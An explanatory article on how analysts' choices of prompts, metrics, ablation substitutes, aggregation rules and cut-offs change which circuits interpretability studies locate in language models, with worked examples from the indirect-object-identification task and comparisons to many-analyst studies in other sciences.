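# Researcher degrees of freedom in locating model behaviors with interpretability methods

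## Locating a behavior inside a model, and the choices the analyst makes

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Much of it is localization, in which a researcher takes a behavior, such as recalling a fact or refusing a request, and argues that it depends on a particular part of the model more than on the rest. If the claim holds, developers can monitor that part for signs of trouble, or change it in the hope of leaving everything else unchanged. But localizing a behavior takes a long analysis, and at most stages the researcher could reasonably have made a different choice. Psychologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom and have documented how badly they can distort results.

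### The parts a claim can name

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. This running list is the residual stream. A stack of layers works on it in order, and each layer contains a set of attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Both add their output to the stream instead of overwriting it. In a simplified version of the notation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use in their survey of the field, one layer turns h into h″ in two steps:

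h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

By the last layer, the stream is the sum of the token's initial numbers and everything the heads and MLPs have added. Localization looks feasible because each part has its own term in this sum. But each part's term depends on earlier terms, so crediting one part with an effect always involves deciding how to treat the others.

An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes weights over the tokens so far and copies in a weighted mix of information from them. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each entry of the result through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies back down to the original size. The entries in the middle are its neurons. From here on, "component" means one attention head or one MLP block. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is a standard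 test model in this field, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 connections among these components, the input and the output.

These engineering units may not be the right ones to name. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations seem to spread over several layers. A researcher who reports an effect of "head 9.9" (layer 9, head 9) has already made a disputable choice to treat a single head as the unit of analysis.

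Localization claims come from three kinds of study. Circuit studies look for a small subgraph of components and connections that produces the behavior, and test it by interfering with the rest of the model. Probing studies train a small classifier, the probe, to read some property from the model's activations, the numbers a layer or component outputs for a given input. If the probe does best at layer 8, analysts treat layer 8 as the place where the model represents the property. Editing studies change selected weights to alter one fact or behavior, usually after a search for the weights that hold it.

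Probing and intervention provide different kinds of evidence. A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Barez and colleagues count probing as mechanistic only when an intervention supports it. Circuit and editing studies do intervene, but in the same survey Barez and colleagues warn that a validated mechanism may not give reliable control of the behavior, and that an analysis may have found only one of several mechanisms.

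### John, Mary and a drink

GPT-2 small, like a human reader, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made it the standard test case, and researchers still use it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, uses it partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score.

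To find out which components matter, a researcher needs a contrasting prompt, called the corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues used the same sentence with three unrelated names, along the lines of "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Lisa gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name stands out as the answer. The researcher then runs the model on the John and Mary sentence while replacing one head's activation with the one from the corrupted run. If the model's preference for "Mary" shrinks, the head was carrying information that mattered. This procedure is called activation patching. It is a form of ablation, the general term for replacing an activation to remove the information it carries.

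The analyst also has to quantify "preference". A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and Wang and colleagues took the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the prompts.

The search ended with a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, some reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, and some copy the other name to the output. When everything outside the circuit was ablated, 87% of the logit difference remained. This percentage measures the circuit's faithfulness, or how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output.

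In the same paper, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three of the main name-copying heads at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads copied the name instead. A researcher who judged those three heads only by removing them could have concluded that they hardly mattered.

### Six choices and a check

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow that earlier circuit studies had in common. Researchers pick a behavior, a set of prompts and a metric, and decide how finely to divide the model. Then they patch activations repeatedly to remove the parts that seem unnecessary. Dividing this workflow further gives six choices, followed by a check of the result. The table compares the IOI study with two alternatives at each point.

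| Step | Wang and colleagues | One alternative | Another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior and prompts | 15 sentence templates with random names | A single template | Only prompts the model answers correctly |
| Metric | Logit difference between the two names | Probability of the right name | Change in the whole output distribution |
| Unit | Attention heads, separately at each token position | Heads and MLP blocks | Connections between components |
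| Intervention | Activations from three-name prompts | Zeros | Average activation over ordinary IOI prompts |
| Aggregation rule | Mean over prompts | Median | Mean of absolute values |
| Cut-off | Heads with a large effect; for one class, the top eight | Every part above a fixed score | Smallest set that reaches a target faithfulness |

A probing study follows the same steps, with the probe's design in place of the intervention. One complete set of choices, from the prompts to the cut-off, is a specification. Six steps with three options each give 3⁶ = 729 specifications, and a typical paper reports one or a handful. Three options per step is a low estimate. Mahale's study of IOI, which took every option from published code, planned 18,480 specifications and could run 15,840, because one of the seven search objectives in the software library crashed every time.

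Some of these choices are easy to miss. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks out of their search because knocking out any single one after the first layer did little harm, but knocking out all of those later blocks together left the model unable to do the task. Their circuit contains only attention heads partly because of that decision. Implementation details can matter too. Conmy and colleagues mention one case where the order in which their algorithm visited the connections affected the result.

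The final check for faithfulness catches some bad specifications, but passing it doesn't rule out other circuits. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, and found it about as faithful as the full one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem with prompts. When the prompts mix two tasks that a model handles through distinct mechanisms, existing methods return a single circuit that combines them, and this circuit can still be highly faithful.

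### Why one honest analysis is enough

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analyzing data, such as whether to gather more data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which measures to combine. In interpretability research, the equivalent is any defensible choice left to the analyst that can change a study's conclusion.

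To show the danger, Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment with 20 undergraduates and got the impossible result that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles made people almost a year and a half younger, judging by their dates of birth (p = .040). They then simulated data with no effect. A researcher free to make four ordinary choices (which outcome to use, whether to add observations, whether to adjust for gender, and which conditions to drop) could get a significant result in 60.7% of samples, instead of the nominal 5%.

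If there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level has a 0.95 probability of producing no false positive. For twenty independent tests, the probability of no false positives is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, which leaves about a 64% chance of at least one.

Real specifications, however, are not independent, because they reuse the same data and share most of their choices. One simulated scenario tested two correlated outcomes and their average. Three independent tests would have produced at least one false positive 14.3% of the time, but these did so 9.5% of the time. The overlap is often much greater in a localization study. If two specifications differ only in the cut-off they apply to the same scores, one of the resulting circuits contains the other. Treating specifications as independent therefore overstates both the risk of a false positive among 729 of them and the support for a result when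 700 agree. Mahale computes no p-values across specifications because they form a designed grid, not a random sample.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that an analyst's choices can invalidate a p-value even when the analyst runs only one analysis. Let y be the data, φ the analyst's choices and T the resulting test. An analyst who fixes the choices in advance computes T(y; φ), while one who fishes computes T for many values of φ and keeps the best. Theca​se between these is T(y; φ(y)), a single test with choices that depend on the data. This analyst hides nothing, but would have run a different and equally reasonable analysis had the data come out differently. The p-value is then invalid because its meaning depends on what the analyst would have done with other data. Gelman and Loken think most researchers work this way, and that they defend themselves against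 an accusation of fishing that critics don't need to make. In a later blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, Gelman (2018) adds that choices made while preparing the data matter just as much as choices in the analysis itself.

An analyst who means to keep "the important" attention heads might plot the scores, notice a gap below the 26th head and draw the line there. If another batch of prompts had put the gap below the 19th, the analyst would have drawn the line there just as confidently. Published work openly describes similar choices. Wang and colleagues preferred average activations to zeros partly because zero is an arbitrary value and partly because zeros gave noisy results in practice. According to Conmy and colleagues, researchers repeat the whole workflow with slightly different prompts or units "until they are satisfied with the explanation". None of this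 is misconduct, and much of it is normal in exploratory science, but it becomes a problem when researchers write up the final analysis as if it had been the only one possible.

Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem where effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Big samples are easy to get for GPT-2, since a researcher can generate 100,000 prompts where a psychology study might recruit 20 undergraduates. But more prompts only reduce noise. Even with an unlimited supply, zero ablation and mean ablation can still pick out different heads. The bigger worry for localization is therefore that several stable, well-measured answers exist and the reader sees only one, rather than the false positives described in psychology textbooks.

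### What happens when many analysts get the same data

Other sciences have measured the effect of analysts' choices directly by giving one dataset to many teams. The closest parallel to localization in language models comes from brain imaging. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 independent teams the same brain scans of 108 people making decisions under risk. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions, fixed beforehand, about whether activity in a particular brain region tracked a particular feature of the task. No two teams chose identical workflows.

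The teams' answers differed too. *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary, lists the share of teams that answered yes to each question, which ranges from about 6% to 84%. Teams nearly all agreed on "no" where the share was lowest, and disagreed most where it was closer to half. On one question 37% of teams said yes, so two teams picked at random would contradict each other about 47% of the time. The commentary objects that the yes-or-no format contributes to the divergence. This is fair, since two teams with almost the same brain map can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Circuit studies have the same weakness because they count each attention head as either in the circuit or out of it.

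Some studies of this kind find more agreement. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (Yücel, Luke and colleagues, 2025), 38 teams analyzed recordings from a light-based method of brain imaging. Nearly 80% of the teams agreed on group-level results, and agreement was highest for hypotheses that earlier literature strongly supported.

Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a stratified random sample of 100 published studies, which addresses the possible objection that organizers of these projects pick contentious questions. They took one claim from each study, and 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses. About 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found the opposite. For 34 of the 100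 claims, every reanalysis reached the original conclusion. If each claim had five reanalyses, each with an independent 74% chance of agreeing with the original, we would expect about 22 such claims, so some claims are clearly more robust than others. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise higher did not get results closer to the original. The analysts could read the original papers, which may have biased their choices toward the published ones.

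In multiverse analysis, one team runs all the alternatives itself, which is easier than recruiting 70 teams. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, lays out the steps: list the points where a decision is open, list the defensible options at each, remove combinations that make no sense together, run everything that remains, and report the whole spread of results. Its example has 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 specifications. Removing combinations matters because options that are defensible separately can be incompatible. In Mahale's grid, for instance, two of the ablation methods never use a corrupted prompt, so varying the prompt for those methods would only have produced duplicates.

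Analysts also need to measure how much any two circuits in a multiverse agree. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, or intersection over union, which is the number of parts the two circuits share divided by the number of parts that appear in at least one of them.

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Two circuits of 26 heads that share 13 have an index of 13/39, or one third, although each contains half of the other. The index expected by chance rises with circuit size. Two random circuits of 200 connections each, drawn from the 32,491 in GPT-2 small, have an expected index of about 0.003, while two random circuits that each include most of the model must overlap heavily. In Mahale's IOI multiverse, the median pair of circuits had an index of 0.04, which is above chance for circuits of typical size there but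 far too low to say that two analysts found the same circuit.

### Noise, method and question

When two specifications disagree, the reason can be one of three quite different things, and the remedy depends on which.

The simplest reason two analyses find different circuits is sampling noise. Another random draw of names and places for the prompts changes the scores slightly, and an attention head near the cut-off drops out. Using more prompts reduces this noise, and error bars show how large it is. It had little effect in Mahale's study, which turned each circuit into a short standard statement about which layers dominate and how large the circuit is. Two specifications produced different statements 73.2% of the time, and holding fixed the random seed that selects the prompts lowered this only to 73.1%.

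A result is sensitive to method if it changes when the question stays the same and only the tool changes. For example, two analysts may both want to know which heads carry the repeated name, but one averages the scores and the other takes medians. If their answers differ, only running both analyses will reveal it. More prompts will not resolve the difference, and an error bar computed within either analysis will not show it.

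Some choices change the question itself. Short and colleagues distinguish defensible specifications, each of which a reviewer would accept on its own, from equivalent specifications, which measure the same thing. In IOI, two defensible metrics are not equivalent. The logit difference compares "Mary" with "John" and ignores every other word, so a head that raises both names' logits equally scores zero. The same head may be vital when the metric is the probability of "Mary", which depends on the whole vocabulary. GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the other in 99.3% of prompts, but gives it an average probability of only 49%.

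The choice of corrupted prompt also affects which heads appear to matter. Suppose the analyst only swaps the roles, so that Mary gives the drink and John receives it. A head that registers only that some name occurs twice will behave identically in both runs and look irrelevant. If the analyst instead uses three different names, no name is repeated, and the same head looks relevant. Both results are correct, because the first comparison tests whether the head's behavior depends on which name is repeated, and the second tests whether it depends on a name being repeated at all.

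This makes any multiverse analysis harder to interpret, including Mahale's. The choice of metric affected the standard statements most, and fixing it reduced the disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%. Some of that drop probably reflects a change of question rather than fragility, since the four metrics measure different things. The metrics were also unevenly represented, because more than half of the specifications yielded no circuit and a single metric supplied 52% of those that did. The remaining 59.4% is harder to dismiss, but it also comes from one small model and one task, and it still mixes choices of tool with choices that can change the question, such as the corrupted prompt.

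## How components are switched off and how the effect is scored

Researchers switch off an attention head or MLP by replacing its output with other numbers, because later layers still take input from every component. The replacement is usually zeros, random noise, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on one other prompt.

To see what each substitute removes, split a head's output into two parts. Let a(x) be the output on prompt x, and let μ be the average output over a reference set of prompts. Then

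a(x) = μ + d(x)

where d(x) is whatever sets this prompt apart from the average. In the John and Mary sentence, μ might carry the information that a name should come next, which holds for every prompt in the set, and d(x) the information that the name is Mary.

### What each substitute keeps

Zero ablation removes both parts. It is the simplest method because it needs no reference prompts. But during training, the later layers adjusted to a head whose output varies around μ. If μ is far from zero, those layers have never received anything like a row of zeros, and the model may fail because the input is unfamiliar, even if the model didn't need the head's information.

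Mean ablation inserts μ, removing d(x) but keeping whatever the reference prompts have in common. The result therefore depends on which prompts the analyst averages and how. Wang and colleagues averaged over three-name sentences, about seven per template, separately at each token position. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) averaged over 96 IOI prompts and pooled all the token positions. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) averaged over 100 arithmetic sums, only at the final equals sign. All three methods are called mean ablation, but a position-by-position average keeps information about where in the sentence the head is working that a pooled average discards.

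Resample ablation, another name for activation patching, replaces a head's output with its output on a different prompt, a(x′) = μ + d(x′). This keeps the common part, μ, but replaces the original prompt's own part with the other prompt's, d(x′), which can greatly change the result. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) asked Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they replaced every component's output with its average, the model was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they instead took every output from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because the model was now answering about the other athlete.

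Researchers can use noise in two ways. One is to add random numbers to the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens), run the model on the result, and take the replacement activations from that run. How much information survives depends on the strength of the noise. The other, which Gong and colleagues use in one of their checks, is to draw random values with the same mean and spread as the head's normal output. This approximately preserves μ and replaces d(x) with random noise.

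Miller and colleagues prefer averages and resampled values because zeros and embedding noise can push a model's activations far outside their normal range. However, an average can also be a value that a component never outputs. For example, if a head outputs +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, its average is 0.

Setting a unit to zero is easier to justify when the unit is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, point out that such a feature is active only when it moves part of the activation away from its average. The autoencoder also adds a constant vector whichever features are active, and this vector remains when a feature is switched off. Zeroing features is therefore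 closer to mean ablation than to zeroing neurons, although zeroing either one is called zero ablation.

### 384 ways to run the test

The substitute value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues list in testing a circuit. The table gives the options for each choice and the settings that two of the earlier studies used for evaluation.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues | Conmy and colleagues |
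|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLPs; the separate inputs of each head, and MLPs; heads and single neurons; sparse features | Heads | Heads and MLPs |
| Component type | Node, edge or branch | Node | Edge |
| Value | Resample, zero, mean or noise | Mean | Resample |
| Token positions | All, or only specified ones | Specified | All |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one | Damage | Damage |
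| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Outside | Outside |

Ablating a node changes a component's output for every later component that uses it, while ablating an edge changes it for only one of them. A branch is an entire route from input to output. Miller and colleagues left branches out of their experiments because the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of layers.

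The last two rows determine what counts as a good result. In a clean run, damaging the circuit should remove the behavior, while damaging everything else should preserve it. In a corrupted run, repairing the circuit should restore the behavior, while repairing everything else should not. Damaging everything else and repairing the circuit can give different results, even though both tests compare the output with the full model's. A repaired head also sends its clean signal along connections outside the circuit, so the repair test can attribute the effects of those connections to the circuit.

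Multiplying the options gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 384 combinations, but some make no sense. For example, repairing a corrupted run requires activations from the clean run, which rules out zeros, averages and noise. Dropping those cases leaves 240. Miller and colleagues also tabulate the settings of seven earlier studies, on subjects from gender bias to Python documentation, and no two used the same combination. The metric is a seventh choice, not counted in these totals.

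### Testing the IOI circuit again

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Write M for the full model and F for the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. The score, which Miller and colleagues call logit difference recovered, is

recovered = 100 × (F_correct − F_incorrect) / (M_correct − M_incorrect)

where each term is the logit of the correct or incorrect name. At 100%, the circuit prefers the right name exactly as strongly as the full model does. A negative score means that it prefers the wrong name.

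A circuit can also score above 100%, outperforming the full model, because ablation can remove components that work against the right answer. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) gives this explanation for recoveries above 100% in some newer circuits.

Miller and colleagues kept the IOI circuit fixed and changed only the test. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Ablating with resampled values gave lower scores than ablating with averages, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, instead of sparing the circuit's heads at the positions Wang and colleagues had specified, also lowered the score.

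The score also rose steadily as more three-name prompts were added to the reference set used for the average. This fits with the lower scores for resampling, since an average over one prompt is just a resampled value. An average over seven still contains some details particular to those prompts. As the reference set grows, these details cancel out and interfere less with the circuit.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular token positions, so the test that matches their hypothesis ablates edges at those positions. The median score on that test was well over 100%, which is awkward for their claim because it means the circuit favored the right answer more strongly than the full model did. Researchers who had seen this result first might have gone back and added some of the components they had left out.

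### Averaging first or dividing first

The formula gives a score for one prompt, and the analyst still has to combine many prompts. Suppose there are two. The full model's logit differences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues averaged first and divided afterwards:

(3 + 1)/2 ÷ (4 + 0.5)/2 = 2 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 89%

Dividing before averaging gives 75% for one prompt and 200% for the other, which average to 137.5%. The model, circuit and ablation are the same, but the first figure suggests that the circuit is missing something and the second that it overshoots.

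Dividing before averaging gives every prompt equal weight, including those on which the full model barely prefers either name. If the full model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, that prompt scores 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave substantially higher scores on IOI, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Averaging first avoids these extreme scores but hides the prompts on which the circuit does badly, because an overshoot on one prompt can offset a failure on another.

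Many studies also subtract a baseline, so that a circuit gets no credit for a preference that the model would have with everything ablated. With m for the metric, C for the circuit and ∅ for the fully ablated model, the score for one prompt becomes

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Hanna and Mueller averaged this ratio over prompts in a study of sentences that readers tend to misparse at first, such as "After the politician signed the bill was…". A perfect match would score 1, but their two circuits in Pythia-70m, a very small model, scored 0.20 and 3.48. They took the 3.48 as a sign that the second circuit lacked many of the features that favor the other reading.

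The baseline can change the verdict as well as the number. Ye and colleagues studied off-by-one addition, in which a model sees examples like 1+1=3 and 2+2=5 and should then complete 3+3= with 7. Their metric is the logit of the ordinary answer (6) minus the logit of the off-by-one answer (7). It was 7.17 for the full model after ordinary sums, −1.26 for the full model after off-by-one sums, and 0.56 for the circuit after off-by-one sums. Taking the ordinary sums as the baseline, they calculated

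(7.17 − 0.56) / (7.17 − (−1.26)) = 78.4%

But 0.56 is positive, so on average the circuit still preferred the ordinary answer. Without a baseline, the score would be 0.56 / −1.26, or −44%. The 78.4% is a reasonable measure of how far the circuit moves the model away from ordinary addition, the shift that Ye and colleagues set out to explain. A reader who sees only "78.4% faithful" would probably assume the circuit usually gets the answer right.

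### A model with two correct circuits

The true circuit in a trained model is unknown, so researchers can't check which ablation found it. Miller and colleagues therefore used tiny transformers made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into a network's weights. Because they had the program, they knew exactly what the network computed.

One of these models, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the fraction of characters so far that are "x". Given y, x, z, x, w, it should output 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4. It has two layers with one attention head each. The program doesn't use the first head or the second MLP, so there are only a few connections to consider.

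The connection from the input to the second-layer head carries information about the characters and their positions, but the head uses only the positions. The positions are the same in every prompt, so this information is entirely in μ. If the researcher resamples the connection from another prompt, the positions don't change and the output stays correct, so the researcher would conclude that the connection isn't part of the circuit. Setting the connection to zero removes the positions, and the model can no longer do the task, which would lead the researcher to include the connection in the circuit.

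This had already misled people. Conmy and colleagues had tested three automatic search methods on X-Proportion, treating the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, although all three methods used or approximated resample ablation. None fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score edges and tested all three against the resample-ablation circuit. All three got perfect scores on this model and on a second compiled one.

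### When a different answer is not an error

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". In IOI, a researcher who wants the circuit to include the components that work out that a name comes next should replace activations with zeros, because average activations already supply that information. A researcher who only wants to know how the model picks Mary over John should use averages. The two methods will produce different circuits, each correct for its own task.

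This explanation is convincing for the choice between zeros and averages, but it doesn't account for everything in the IOI re-test. Researchers who average over 100 reference prompts instead of seven aren't asking a new question about GPT-2, so a score that changes with the size of the reference set is just sensitive to method. Miller and colleagues themselves say the right choice for edges and token positions is to test the circuit as its discoverers stated it.

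Choosing between averages and resampled values is harder. Both keep μ and remove d(x), but resampling also adds competing information. A circuit that identifies Mary when no other name competes with hers may fail when the rest of the model is processing three other names. Whether the circuit should withstand that depends on what its discoverers claimed about it.

Researchers whose circuit fails under one ablation can excuse the failure afterwards by claiming that the ablation tested the wrong thing. That claim is much more credible if they said in advance what the circuit had to do by itself and what the rest of the model was allowed to supply.

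### Results that researchers repeated with several substitutes

Some recent studies rerun their own results with different substitutes, and in the off-by-one addition study the result held. Gemma-2 9B, given 16 examples, got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. Ye and colleagues had identified six heads that seemed to supply the "+1", and they replaced these heads' outputs with those from a matching prompt of ordinary sums. Off-by-one accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

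Ablating the heads with averages and with zeros gave the same 0% and 100%. The result with zeros is the most informative, because zeros also remove whatever these heads contribute to every prompt. The model still added correctly, so the heads do not seem to be needed for ordinary addition. However, because accuracy cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, it would miss any difference in how strongly each ablation shifts the logits.

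Gong and colleagues tested a search method with four substitutes. Their target was the IOI circuit's backup heads, which ablating heads one at a time tends to miss. Removing the three main name-copying heads along with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The method, conditional co-ablation, measures each head's effect twice and takes the difference:

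growth(u) = E(u, main heads removed) − E(u, main heads present)

Here E is the size of the shift in the model's output distribution when the researcher ablates head u. A backup head should have a small effect at first and a much larger one once the main heads are removed. Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 other heads by how much their effect grew and computed the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would give an AUC of about 0.5.

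| Method | Zero | Mean | Resample | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating one head at a time | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

Conditional co-ablation scores highest in every column, and its score varies by only 0.033. The subtraction may partly explain this stability, since a disturbance that a substitute causes in both measurements will largely cancel. Similar AUCs don't guarantee that the same heads rank highest each time, but the main finding doesn't depend on the substitute.

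The ranking of the weaker methods is less certain. In the main comparison, which uses zeros, the best established method that uses only the intact model scored 0.665. Ablating one head at a time scores higher than that if the analyst uses averages instead, but the established method might also have improved with averages.

Senthil Kumar's docstring circuits instead use resample ablation, in which a removed connection passes on its activation from a corrupted prompt. The model's task is to continue the documentation of a Python function with the correct argument name. Circuit Condensation removes connections in rounds and, after each cut, trains a small add-on to the model's weights so that the remaining connections can produce the behavior. With resample ablation, the finished circuits for Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B each get at least 97% of test prompts right.

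With averages instead, a 64-connection circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-connection circuit in Llama-3.2-3B both scored 0%, below the 25% that guessing among the four argument names would have scored. A 512-connection circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 92%.

The share of connections left out seems to explain this sensitivity better than the training does, although the add-on was trained to cope with resampled values and never with averages. The two circuits that collapsed kept 1.8% and 2.5% of their models' connections, and the one that survived kept 5.7%. Three circuits are limited evidence, but Senthil Kumar found similar sensitivity in circuits from frozen models, which had no such training, when those circuits left out a comparable share of the connections. Senthil Kumar also reports that the frozen circuits that withstand other ablations generally keep most of the model.

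Averages are not always the harsher test. When Miller and colleagues re-tested an older docstring circuit in a small attention-only model, ablating edges with averages gave a better score than resampling them.

The other two results may also have held because the researchers replaced so little of the model. Ye and colleagues replaced six of Gemma-2 9B's 672 heads, and Gong and colleagues never replaced more than four of GPT-2 small's 144 at once in this comparison, so nearly all of each model still ran on its own activations. In the docstring tests, more than 94% of the connections carried substitute values, so the choice of substitute could affect the result far more. The studies also differ in model, task and metric, and nobody has varied the replaced share alone across all of them. Still, a faithfulness test of any small circuit replaces nearly everything outside it, and a result that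 holds under four ways of removing a few heads is weak evidence of how such a test would come out.

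## How scores are averaged and cut into a circuit

Ablating an edge shows how much it matters on one prompt, but a circuit is a single list of edges for the whole behavior. To get that list, the analyst scores every edge on every prompt, combines each edge's scores into one number, and decides how many edges to keep.

### Measuring every edge, or estimating it

The direct method is to patch the edges one at a time. Write L(x) for the metric on prompt x, a for the activation that edge e carries on that prompt, and a′ for the activation it carries on the corrupted prompt. The edge's effect is

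Δ(e, x) = L(x, with a′ in place of a) − L(x)

Measuring the effect of one edge on one prompt takes a separate run of the model, so measuring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts takes more than 32 million runs.

Conmy and colleagues organized such runs into an algorithm called ACDC, which starts at the model's output and works backward. It deletes an edge for good if the deletion passes this test:

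D(M, H without e) − D(M, H) < τ

Here M is the full model, H is what remains of it so far, and τ is a threshold the analyst sets. D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over prompts. One test was Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

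ACDC is still slow, because it needs a new run for each edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the runs with an estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP). They take the slope of the metric at the clean activation and assume that the metric follows a straight line from there to the corrupted one:

EAP(e, x) = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

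The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to score all 32,491 edges. The backward pass is the procedure that computes slopes during training.

EAP's linear approximation is often inaccurate. On the docstring task, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. Even so, Syed and colleagues found that EAP matched published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

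EAP misses an edge's effect entirely when the metric's slope at the clean activation is zero. Suppose the metric is (a − 1)², the clean activation is 1 and the corrupted one is 0. Patching raises the metric from 0 to 1, but the slope at a = 1 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. This happens to every edge when the metric is the KL divergence from the unpatched model, because that divergence is at its minimum before patching.

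Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed a fix called EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It averages the slope over m blends of the corrupted prompt x′ and the clean prompt x:

EAP-IG(e, x) = (a′ − a) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂a, with each slope taken at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m

The blending happens in the embeddings because sentences themselves can't be averaged. If the activation in the example changes in proportion to the blend, five steps give slopes of −1.6, −1.2, −0.8, −0.4 and 0. These average −0.8, which gives a score of 0.8, close to the true effect of 1. With 200 steps, the score would be 0.995. Hanna and colleagues use 5 steps and some later researchers use 200, so the number of steps is another choice left to the researcher.

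Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. But on IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, circuits from both methods leveled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8. An analyst who uses gradients to save time can therefore end up with a worse circuit and be unable to tell from the scores alone.

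### Three averages, three circuits

Suppose an analyst has scored three edges on five prompts and can keep two of them.

| Edge | Prompts 1 to 4 | Prompt 5 | Mean | Median | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 each | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0 each | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.35 each | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

The mean keeps A and B, the median keeps A and C, and the mean absolute value keeps B and C. Any two of these circuits share one edge out of three, so their Jaccard index is 1/3.

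All three rules are defensible. The mean reflects the total effect over the prompts, so one extreme prompt is enough to include B in the circuit. The median reflects the typical prompt, on which B does nothing. The mean absolute value counts an edge's effect in either direction, which raises C's score because C supports the answer on four prompts and opposes it on the fifth.

The two gradient methods differ on this point. Syed and colleagues take the absolute value of each prompt's score and then average, which would select B and C. The usual procedure for EAP-IG averages the signed scores and takes the absolute value only when ranking the edges, which would select A and B. A third option is to rank by signed scores and drop edges that work against the answer. Hanna and colleagues point out that this would make the circuit perform better but leave out parts of the model that affect the behavior.

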